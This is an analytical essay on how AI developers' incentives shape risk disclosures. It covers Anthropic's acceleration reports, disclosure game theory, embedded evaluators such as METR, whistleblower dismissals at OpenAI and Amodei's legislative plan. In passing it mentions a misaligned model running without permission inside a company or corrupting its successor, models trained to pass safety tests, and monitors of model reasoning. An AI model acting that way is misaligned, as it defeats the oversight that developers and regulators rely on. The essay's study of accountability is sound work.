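Anthropic may have understated the acceleration because admitting it would have been inconvenient. It made a presentation error in each report, counting a missing answer as a "no" in February and leaving out an important doubt in August, and both errors made AI seem less capable. If such errors were equally likely to make AI seem more or less capable, two would both make it seem less capable a quarter of the time, so this pattern is only weak evidence. The August omission is stronger evidence, because Anthropic's staff had written that exceeding a factor of two was plausible, and the public didn't learn this until METR reported it.

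But the payoff model described earlier predicts little understating here. Crossing the threshold would not have stopped Anthropic from training or selling models, and much of the burden lay in security work and outside review. Many investors would also have welcomed evidence that AI was speeding up its research. Four weeks after the August report, Amodei called on the industry to slow down, with AI-driven acceleration as his first concern. Public evidence of that acceleration would have strengthened his case.

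Honest uncertainty better explains the August verdict. If we treat METR's confidence interval as a rough range of probabilities, there is about a 40% chance that Anthropic's true rate was more than double the earlier one. At that probability, Anthropic had not met the threshold if "observe or expect" means "more likely than not", but it had if a serious possibility is enough. Anthropic's policy doesn't specify how much confidence the doubling requires, although for the role of AI it requires only that the explanation be plausible.

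The policy is also vague about whose progress counts, since the pace of "AI progress" could mean that of Anthropic's own models or of the whole field. METR's estimate with all developers included was 1.4, well short of a doubling. Most of METR's researchers also leaned towards "not crossed" in July, which is good evidence that a careful person with no financial stake could have reached Anthropic's verdict.

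Measurement delay probably mattered too. Benchmark scores reflect how fast research was going months earlier, when researchers were developing the methods behind the latest model. Averaging adds to the delay. If the rate of progress suddenly doubles and stays there, a measurement over the past twelve months will show only a 1.5-fold acceleration after six months, because half of the period still reflects the old rate. It will show the full doubling after a year.

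Published estimates of the acceleration rose from at least 1.5 in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in late September, to about 1.7 in a later card and 1.9 in METR's November figure. Specialists outside the company were also slow to recognise the change. In May, Todd (2026) was still considering, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, whether a jump in scores was due to chance, catching up, more computing power or help from AI. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz.

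Slow measurements can't explain why the public and private versions of the August report differed, because both rested on the same data. Anthropic also had an earlier signal than its benchmark scores, since the private report already included the leading indicator that METR put at 1.97. The vague threshold and slow measurements can explain why Anthropic said "not yet" in August, but not why it left out its doubts. It may have wanted to seem reassuring, to keep the details confidential or just to keep the summary short.

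### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The most useful evidence would be the forecasts Anthropic's staff made in July. Because the threshold covers expected acceleration, a forecast well above two would mean Anthropic had met its own definition and denied it. If staff forecast 1.6 and the next models surprised them, slow measurement would be the better explanation. METR saw some forecasts for future models, but Anthropic redacted them.

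Someone with access could also apply METR's November method to the scores available on 15 July. A result near 1.9 would mean the evidence had hardly changed by November, and Anthropic had either analysed it differently or lowered its standard of proof. A result near 1.4 would mean new data accounted for most of the difference. Drafts of the August report would help explain why the doubt is missing, particularly if they showed who had cut it and what reason they gave.

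Future judgements would be easier to check if Anthropic fixed the index, the baseline and the required level of confidence in advance, and then published a probability instead of a yes or no. If Anthropic had said in August that it saw a 40% chance it had crossed the threshold, readers would have known then most of what they learned in November. After several reports, outsiders could see whether the probabilities were usually too low, which would suggest that the company was playing down its progress, since honest forecasters make mistakes in both directions.

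## Disclosure rules that make accurate reporting worthwhile

Anthropic can choose whether its next risk report gives a probability or another "not yet". A regulator that wants accurate reports from every developer needs to make accurate reporting the better choice for them. In theory, that takes very little. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that companies will voluntarily reveal even unwelcome facts if they can prove them at no cost and their audience assumes the worst when they stay silent.

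Grossman and Milgrom wrote about sellers who want buyers to think well of a product. A developer near a regulatory threshold instead wants officials to think its model is weak, so the assumption that hurts a silent developer most is that its model is strong. Suppose models' capability scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each developer knows its own model's score and can prove it at no cost.

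If nobody discloses anything, the regulator's best guess for every model is the average, 50. A developer whose model scores 30 gains by proving it, as does every other developer below 50. The regulator now knows that any silent developer has a model between 50 and 100, and guesses 75. Developers between 50 and 75 then prove their scores too, which raises the guess to 87.5, and so on. This stops only when the guess, s, equals the average score of the developers above s:

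s = (s + 100)/2

The only solution is s = 100. Only a developer with the most capable model possible gains nothing from disclosure, so observers can infer its model's capability from its silence.

By the same logic, customers should treat a missing benchmark score as a bad one. A developer that published nothing would look highly capable to a sceptical regulator and less capable to a sceptical customer, the opposite of what it wants.

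### Why frontier developers can stay silent

The argument begins with a developer proving that its model scores only 30, but it is especially hard to prove that an AI model is weak. A failed test may reflect only poor elicitation, so developers of weak models can't easily distinguish themselves from developers of strong ones. But they can prove that they used little computation, which is one advantage of thresholds based on training compute.

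Risk is even harder to check than ability. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies seldom make structured, standardised claims about risk that someone could cleanly verify or refute. They publish results on tests of whether models behave as intended, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests.

Proof also costs staff time and may reveal secrets. Let c be the cost of proving a score, measured as the number of points by which a developer would let the regulator overrate its model to avoid that cost. A developer with score t is indifferent between proving it and staying silent with everyone above it when

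t + c = (t + 100)/2

which gives t = 100 − 2c.

| Cost of proof (points) | Developers who stay silent | Regulator's guess about them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only a developer at 100 | 100 |
| 10 | Above 80 | 90 |
| 25 | Above 50 | 75 |
| 50 | Everyone | 50 |

The regulator most needs to hear from the developers who stay silent. In practice the problem may be worse than the table suggests, because competitors can probably learn more from a leading model's test results than from an ordinary model's, so developers of leading models have the most to lose by proving what their models can do.

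Developers may also not know what their own models can do. Suppose one in five has no useful evidence, and the regulator can't tell which. A developer may then be silent because it has nothing to report. The average score of all silent developers, including those that know their scores, settles at about 69 instead of 100, so a developer that knows its model scores 90 can stay silent and be mistaken for one that doesn't know. Anthropic's reliance on a survey of 16 staff shows that real developers can plausibly claim not to know.

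Finally, the regulator must be allowed to assume the worst about a company that discloses nothing. A court might not let an agency impose heavy duties on a company merely for its silence. The EU comes closest to allowing this assumption, because a developer whose model exceeds its computing threshold has to argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

### Reports with penalties

Since legislators can't infer a developer's capabilities from its silence, they have to change its incentives. In the earlier model, a developer benefits from understating its capabilities when K − G > pF, where K is the burden of being above a threshold, G is the gain from seeming capable, p is the chance of detection and F is the penalty.

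Mandatory reports with penalties for false statements mainly raise F. They also raise p a little, because they put a claim on record that an employee or tester can later contradict. California's SB 53 takes this approach. In the EU, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Developers who follow it send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their riskiest models, with test results and their reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

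*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the thinking behind SB 53. The state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies get powers to check. The resulting evidence should also help legislators write better laws later. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. (One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.)

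California's penalties are too small to deter much understating on their own. If a developer could save $50 million by understating and had a one-in-ten chance of being caught, only a penalty of more than $500 million would deter it.

Even a huge penalty for false reporting wouldn't stop a developer from running weak tests and honestly reporting that it found little. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring each report to give the best result anyone at the company has obtained for each dangerous ability, along with the tools and number of attempts used. Publishing only the weaker of two results would then be illegal. But the reporting requirements would need constant revision, because tests that distinguish between models now may be useless in a year.

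### Reporting more than the finished product

A developer can also report a misleadingly low result by testing only the version of a model that refuses dangerous requests. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) propose that companies report results both before and after safeguards are applied. They tested four models on questions about potentially dangerous chemistry, then rewrote the questions as requests someone might make while building a chemical weapon.

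| Model | Correct answers to chemistry questions | Dangerous requests the model complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o look equally dangerous if judged only by their knowledge scores. Judging by refusals alone would group o1 with Gemini 1.5 Pro, although an attacker who got past o1's safeguards, or stole the model, would gain much more from it than from Gemini.

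Requiring both results raises F for a developer that would otherwise leave out the less convenient one. It could also reduce K if regulators let a company with good safeguards admit to a dangerous ability without facing the heaviest restrictions. Anthropic stressed Mythos's power in April 2026 and Fable 5's safeguards in June. Two such figures would have helped officials see how those claims fitted together.

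The main weakness is that only the developer normally has the version without safeguards, so outsiders can't verify its scores. Bowen and colleagues had to use questions harmless enough to get past the models' filters. They recommend giving government testing institutes secure access to the versions without safeguards.

Rules that apply only at release also miss models in internal use. A duty to report on these models raises p, which is otherwise close to zero for a model that outsiders can't try. Internal use also matters for safety. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that a misaligned model might run without permission inside a company or try to corrupt its successor long before release. But officials have little to compare a written report on an internal model with unless someone else can examine the model.

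### Testers who need permission

Outside testing raises p because a second group might find an ability that the developer missed or didn't report. But until recently, testers often received only the nearly finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research argues that testing so late could not have caught the behaviour behind OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it would benefit if companies took its advice, but the timing of the incident supports its argument.

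A developer that chooses its own tester can choose a lenient one. Suppose a model is above a threshold and each of three testers independently has a 50% chance of noticing. If the developer can consult all three and publish whichever report it prefers, it will get at least one favourable report 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5^3).

Companies in other industries have exploited this kind of choice. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) found that these auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. In a two-year experiment, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a common fund and checked some of their readings. The auditors became more truthful, and the factories polluted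 less. The conflict of interest is the same in AI, although a model's capabilities are harder to measure than smoke.

Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework adopts part of this solution. According to The Decoder, it would require developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and would rate and assign evaluators to stop companies from shopping for a lenient one. It would also penalize false statements and require a risk report at least every six months. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York already require safety frameworks and model reports, but that the company's plan adds regular independent evaluations and reports on a developer's overall risk.

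Embedded evaluators should raise p further, because they can see failed experiments, internal models and how a company handles warnings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff were working in Anthropic's offices, using company equipment. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

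All this still depended on Anthropic's permission. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to decline an audit. Embedded evaluators also lack the legal authority of the supervisors who work inside banks, to whom Amodei had compared them.

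METR's record is a partial answer to Gyges. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the August risk report and said how much of its evidence Anthropic had redacted. But an evaluator that expects to need access again next year may soften its criticism without being asked, and outsiders wouldn't know. A legal right of access would reduce this pressure, as would a rule requiring companies to give their reasons when they end an evaluator's access.

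Anthropic can still require METR to remove some sensitive findings, though in its earlier study METR could say when a conclusion depended on them. Cotra, who works at METR but was speaking for herself, thinks it is too early to rely on evaluators simply to verify companies' claims. If the evidence stays private, other researchers can't criticise it, and the field can't work out what a good safety standard would be. On that view, a trusted evaluator is useful partly because it can get more of the evidence published.

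### What employees can tell outsiders

Whistleblower protection also raises p. Suppose 20 employees know that a report understates a model's ability, and each independently has a 5% chance of telling the authorities. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

If fear of dismissal cuts each employee's chance of speaking up to 1%, the total chance of detection falls to 18%. In the earlier invented example, the company gained by understating when the chance of detection was below 35%, so this fear alone could make an honest company dishonest. The exact numbers are unreliable because real colleagues influence one another, but small changes in each employee's willingness to speak up can add up to a large change in the chance of detection.

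SB 53 bars large developers from retaliating against staff who assess catastrophic risks if those staff report a serious danger or a violation to state or federal authorities, or to people inside the company with power to act. The law doesn't list outside evaluators among the recipients of protected reports. This matters because much of what evaluators learn comes from ordinary conversations with staff, who may not think of themselves as whistleblowers.

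On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that a thorough investigation found they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that the company denied the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details of what the three had done.

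The researchers give a different account. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He wrote that OpenAI had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that internal policies for the investigation were still being developed while it was under way, and that Korbak had tried to follow them.

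Balesni had been negotiating with other companies about keeping models' written reasoning readable to human monitors. The letter says senior staff knew about this work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang's case was unrelated to evaluators. She had access to an executive's email for recruiting. The letter says that she asked for this access to be removed, that IT failed to act, and that she then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking to the press.

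Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company can have good reason to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, and privacy or legal advice may explain why OpenAI gave no details. The researchers know more than they could put in a public letter, but they also have their reputations to defend. But p depends mostly on what their former colleagues now believe. An employee who thinks speaking frankly to METR might end her career will tell it less, even if OpenAI had sound reasons for all three dismissals.

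Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and to keep Sam Altman's September promise to give evaluators employee-like access. Clear written rules would prevent further breaches of trust if OpenAI's account is right, and would stop the company from inventing a breach afterwards if the researchers' account is right.

Whistleblowing can expose hidden results, but even the strongest legal protection doesn't let an employee report a result that nobody tried to obtain.

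### Making the accurate answer cheaper

The remedies so far raise the expected cost of understating. Legislators can also reduce what a developer saves by it.

With a single threshold, a small difference in score can greatly change a developer's costs. Suppose a duty costing $100 million applies to every model that scores above 50. A developer whose model scores 51 can avoid the whole cost by reporting two points less. If the cost rose gradually, by $2 million a point between 25 and 75, underreporting by two points would save only $4 million. To save much more, the developer would have to understate the score by a lot, which testers are more likely to notice.

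Gradual duties reduce K near any one point on the scale, but they require measurements precise enough to tell the steps apart. METR's 95% confidence interval for the time horizon of Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. If a rule had five steps inside that range, officials and the developer would argue about which step applied. Gradual duties would also give more developers a small incentive to shade their results, whereas a single threshold mainly affects those close to it.

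Duties tied to the company remove the problem more completely. A developer that must report and admit evaluators because of its size has to do so whatever it says about a particular model. The burden it can avoid by understating, K in the payoff model, falls to zero. By understating, it would then only lose customers' good opinion and risk a penalty. The revenue tests in California and New York already move in this direction. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for making features of the company, such as its spending on AI research, the main trigger.

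A revenue threshold can exempt a small company with a dangerous model. Such a company might, for instance, remove the safeguards from a powerful model that anyone can download. A large company could also move risky work to a partner below the threshold, though California partly prevents this by counting affiliates' revenue.

Company-based duties are also better suited to disclosure than to restricting particular models. A large developer can reasonably keep records, publish reports and give evaluators access for all its models. Few people would want the government to delay a harmless model just because its maker is rich. A decision to restrict a model has to depend on what that model can do, so developers will still have some reason to understate capabilities wherever regulators have that power. But regulators would have better evidence for the decision if they had collected it under duties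 that the developer couldn't escape.

### Amodei's plan

Amodei's November 2026 essay, which he calls an early outline of legislation, combines several of these remedies. As Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, companies would assess risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or deploy it internally, and would report serious incidents. They would share the most sensitive facts with evaluators or regulators. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models. Embedded evaluators would get roughly the access that employees have, this time by law.

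These measures would substantially raise p, the chance of detection. But the plan would also let government block releases, internal deployments and training runs that pose an unacceptable risk, which would raise K. In the earlier example, K was $100 million, G was $30 million and the penalty F was $200 million. If a caught developer also had to comply, understating was profitable when the chance of detection was below 26%. If the threat of a block raised K to $1 billion, understating would be profitable at any chance below 83%. Lowering that threshold back to 26% would take a penalty of about $2.8 billion. A government that gains the power to block models therefore needs much stronger penalties or much better detection than one that only collects reports.

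Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI law. That would raise F for a developer that understated its model's capabilities if the model later did damage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei both on this and that liability isn't enough by itself, because a catastrophe could cost far more than a company and its insurers can pay.

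The plan also leaves states more room to regulate than Anthropic's June framework did. Anthropic was then willing to let Congress override state rules on frontier safety if the federal regime was at least as strict. In November, Amodei wanted federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. If companies learned to evade a reporting rule, a state could then fix it without waiting for Congress.

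The hardest part of any such law is deciding what to measure and who should measure it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed a proposal that OpenAI published eight days before Anthropic's framework. It found that OpenAI had described the override of state law in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and testing institutions the system would depend on. If legislators followed the same priorities, developers would gain protection from state law long before anyone could check their reports.

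Amodei himself writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. It is uncertain whether Congress will act. Democrats take control in January, but Steven Cohen, a Columbia University professor whom Stanton quotes, expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation they pass.

### Telling the government, evaluators and the public

Secrecy sometimes protects the public. A full account of how a model designed a pathogen would help people who want to make one. Commercial and safety reasons for secrecy can also overlap, as they did in the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's study. Rules that forced companies to publish everything would therefore do some harm. They would also add to the burden of proving claims, which makes developers prefer silence.

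But a fact that is too dangerous to publish may be safe to show to a few officials or evaluators. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely about what to make public and when.

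The government needed the details to judge which of its own systems are exposed and to decide how quickly the country should replace the affected cryptography. On 2 December, before the companies' announcement, officials had urged a faster move to newer standards, which rest on different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies plan to finish that move in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later.

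Telling only the government would not have been enough, because banks, hospitals and software companies have to replace their own systems, and most of them learn about such threats from public notices. An intelligence agency may also be tempted to keep a weakness secret in order to exploit it. Nothing suggests this happened here, since the National Security Agency publicly pressed for the switch.

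The public learned that the weaknesses exist, that the companies see no immediate threat and that the newer standards are unaffected, but not which algorithms are weak or how the models found the weaknesses. The companies had good reason to withhold the method, because an attacker could use it. Naming the algorithms would have helped defenders decide what to replace first, but it would also have shown attackers where to look. Secrecy gives only temporary protection, however. The companies point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research, so others may find the same weaknesses.

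Vague warnings can also cause problems. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that the government issued two notices on 2 December. In one, three agencies found no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the National Security Agency alone described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Both can be true if the danger is serious but not yet urgent, though Reuters could not immediately reconcile them. Owners of bitcoin, which depends on one common kind of cryptography, couldn't tell from the companies' statement whether that kind was affected.

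The companies also withheld the exact dates of the discoveries, and they don't mention any outside evaluator in their statement. So the public can't check how promptly they told the government, or how long they had models with this ability before anyone else knew. An evaluator with access to the records could confirm the dates and judge whether the companies had described the threat fairly, without seeing enough of the mathematics to repeat the attack. It could publish its conclusion and say what it couldn't examine.

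The companies could also let the public check some of this later. They could publish cryptographic hashes of their dated findings, as Anthropic did for the software flaws that Mythos found, and preferably have an evaluator confirm the dates. Once the vulnerable systems have been replaced, the companies could release the documents so that anyone could compare what they knew with what they told people at the time.
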